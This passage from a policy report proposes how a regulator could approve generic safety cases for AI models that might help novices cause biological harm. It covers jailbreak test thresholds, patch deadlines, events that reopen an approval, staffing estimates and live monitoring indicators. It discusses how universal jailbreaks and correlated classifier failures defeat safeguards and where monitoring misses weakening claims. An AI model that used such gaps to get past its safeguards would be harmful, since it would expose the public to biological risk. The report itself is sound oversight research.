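- Suppose they had not. Each claim is 95 per cent likely only if the experts understood the pathway, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they did not, in which case the argument collapses. The total is 0.9 × 0.77, or about 70 per cent.

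Reviewers can easily miss the second situation when each assesses only one claim. Someone should therefore list the people, data and tools that several claims share, and estimate separately how likely each is to be flawed.

Shared causes of failure always weaken layered protection, as in the earlier example of containment and monitoring. If a developer trains the classifier for requests and the classifier for answers on the same examples, both may miss the same harmful material.

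A regulator should not set a pass mark for any of these totals. Under both methods, every additional uncertain claim lowers the score, so a developer could improve its result by leaving out an awkward claim. The numbers are more useful for deciding where to work next. In one example from Barrett and colleagues, settling one doubt raised overall confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while settling another raised it only to 20. The people who formally weighed the evidence in the DeepMind review also found the exercise valuable, because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they could not use the outputs directly.

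### Conditions and limitations

The regulator approves the case for assistants that meet these conditions:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model scores no higher on biology tests than the most capable model the regulator attacked | The regulator, or a reviewer it appoints, runs the tests |
| Its safeguards are at least as strict as those tested on a model of equal or greater ability | Compare versions and settings with the approved list |
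| Users reach it only through the developer's servers and cannot retrain it | Inspect the service and its customer terms |
| It cannot order materials or control laboratory equipment | Check the list of tools from a test account |
| No more than 1 per cent of the regulator's collection of old jailbreaks succeed | Run the collection before each release |
| The developer patches serious jailbreaks within 48 hours | Report a few and time the response |
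| The approval is less than 12 months old | Check the date |

The second condition closes the kind of gap that NRC staff found in the TRISO tests, where the highest values came from separate tests.

The approval should also state its limits. The regulator has made no finding about trained biologists, who may need less help and know better what to ask, or about versions of the model for vetted researchers, which may have looser filters. The approval covers only harm that takes a novice at least two weeks of work, because the uplift model assumes that nobody succeeds sooner. Clymer and colleagues admit that their argument is hard to make where an attacker needs only a few answers or could act within days, since the developer would have no time to respond.

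Each developer still writes a specific case for each model. It shows that the model meets the conditions, then addresses anything the generic case does not cover, such as a new tool that lets the assistant work unattended for a week.

### Events that reopen the approval

Google DeepMind's safety framework says that the company may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) welcomed the monitoring but wanted more detail on what would make an update necessary. A regulator can supply that detail by naming the events in the approval itself:

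| Event | Immediate step | What the regulator reviews again |
|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak works on most harmful questions in two or more covered models | Developers patch it, and no new model may cite the approval until a retest | Red team and repair |
| The uplift model predicts that risk will exceed T within a month | Developers strengthen safeguards or restrict access | Risk estimate |
| A new model scores above the ability limit | That model needs a full review of its own | Coverage, if the group wants to raise the limit |
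| Experts identify another plausible pathway | The group replies within 30 days | Pathway |
| A developer misses a repair deadline or withholds a result | That developer can no longer cite the approval | Repair, and the developer's other evidence |
| A covered model contributes to a serious incident | The regulator decides within 72 hours whether to suspend the approval | All five claims |
| Six months pass without any of these | Staff go through the register of assumptions | Whatever has changed |

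*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, supports this mixture. Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought that a fixed schedule was not enough and that changes in the evidence should also prompt updates. A fixed schedule can be too slow when things change quickly and create unnecessary work when they don't. The workshop also recommended recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, so that staff can see which assumptions a new report might undermine. Useful sources of evidence include threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how hostile users try to use the models.

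The developer also needs evidence for its deadlines. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T because novices still needed time to finish their attempts, so a one-month repair deadline was short enough. A more capable model could speed up those attempts and make a one-month deadline too long, so the regulator should repeat the simulation whenever it raises the ability limit.

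In most of these cases, assistants already in use could stay available, with extra monitoring, while the regulator reviews the approval again. This is a compromise, because staff would hesitate to reopen an approval for anything short of a disaster if doing so automatically shut down seven products. But when the evidence suggests that the risk is already above T, the developers should restrict access before disputing the evidence.

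### How many people it takes

Suppose the regulator reviews 24 models a year, a full review takes 2,000 hours, and each employee has 1,500 hours a year for review work after leave, training and meetings. The regulator then needs 32 people. Suppose also that a generic review takes 6,000 hours and halves the time for each model:

| Arrangement | Hours per year | People |
|---|---|---|
| 24 full model reviews | 24 × 2,000 = 48,000 | 32 |
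| One generic review and 24 shorter model reviews | 6,000 + 24 × 1,000 = 30,000 | 20 |
| The same, but with the generic review done four times | 24,000 + 24,000 = 48,000 | 32 |
| One full generic review and three partial ones of 1,500 hours | 6,000 + 4,500 + 24,000 = 34,500 | 23 |

The regulator needs 12 fewer staff if the generic review stays valid for a year, but no fewer if it has to repeat the whole review every quarter. Repeating only part of the review keeps most of the saving, which is a practical reason to link each event that reopens the review to particular claims.

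None of these inputs comes from experience with generic AI cases. The DeepMind review provides one real figure for the time needed to review a single case. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. That is roughly four months of one person's time, or about 500 hours at 1,500 hours a year, which is a quarter of the figure assumed here. But those reviewers worked mainly from published documents and had little contact with the company. A regulator that runs its own red team would need much longer.

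If a full model review took only 500 hours, the generic approach would save nothing. The regulator would need 12,000 hours either for 24 separate reviews or for a generic review plus 24 reviews of 250 hours each. If a full review takes 2,000 hours but the generic case cuts that by a quarter instead of a half, the approach saves less and the regulator needs 28 people. The regulator should therefore record its hours from the first review and be ready to abandon the generic approach.

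The totals also don't show busy periods. A staff of 20 can supply 2,500 hours in an average month, but if the four developers submit five models between them in the same month, the shorter reviews alone would take 5,000 hours. The staff also aren't interchangeable, since a biologist can't take over from a red-teamer who is ill.

### Do models change too fast?

The strongest reason to doubt this scheme is that the approved models may be obsolete before the approval is much use. By AISI's faster estimate, which was for cyber tasks, the length of task a model could do doubled every 4.7 months. If models' abilities in biology improved at the same pace, and each approval allowed for one doubling, the regulator would need to do about two and a half full generic reviews a year. It would then need about 26 people, which would halve the saving.

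One response is a dynamic safety case, which developers keep connected to current data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, and describes a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues to link claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. In the biological case, these might be the share of old jailbreaks that succeed, the hours from report to patch, and the red team's time to its first success. When a measurement crosses its limit, software marks the claims that depend on it for staff to review. This fits the view of Feakins and colleagues that a safety case should stay in use throughout a system's life. A dynamic case could also turn many full reviews into partial ones.

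The regulator can't rely on live data alone. According to *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on safety-relevant machine learning, monitoring of this kind usually shows whether a system has broken a limit, but not how much confidence in its safety has changed. If patching times rise from 20 hours to 40 under a 48-hour limit, the display stays green even though the repair claim has become weaker. No indicator will reveal a second pathway that nobody has thought of. The developers also supply most of the data, so the regulator has to check some of it at the source.

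Another response is continuous supervision, in which particular officials follow one company all year, with the right to see its records and question its staff. Bank regulators do this. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. On that scale, four AI developers would need 60 to 80 supervisors, far more than the 32 reviewers the regulator started with. Assigning two supervisors to each developer would add eight people to the 23 needed for one full and three partial generic reviews. The total would be 31, only one fewer than the original 32. In return, the regulator would hear about a new architecture or a failing classifier months before it appeared in a submission.

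Supervisors who spend all year with one company may come to share its views, or hope to work there. The regulator can move them between developers every few years, make them wait before joining a company they have supervised, and regularly compare how all four developers handle the same problem. It could also borrow a safeguard from ONR's approach to continuous review, which lets a nuclear operator spread its safety review over ten years, topic by topic, but requires it to bring the findings together at the end and judge the plant as a whole.

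The objection is right about test results for particular models and classifiers, which can go out of date with the next release. It is weaker for identity checks, repair procedures and the testing method, which could be used for several generations of models. The regulator could approve these longer-lasting parts for a year and retest the classifiers with every new model. If it still had to redo the full generic review four times a year, it would do better to review each model separately.
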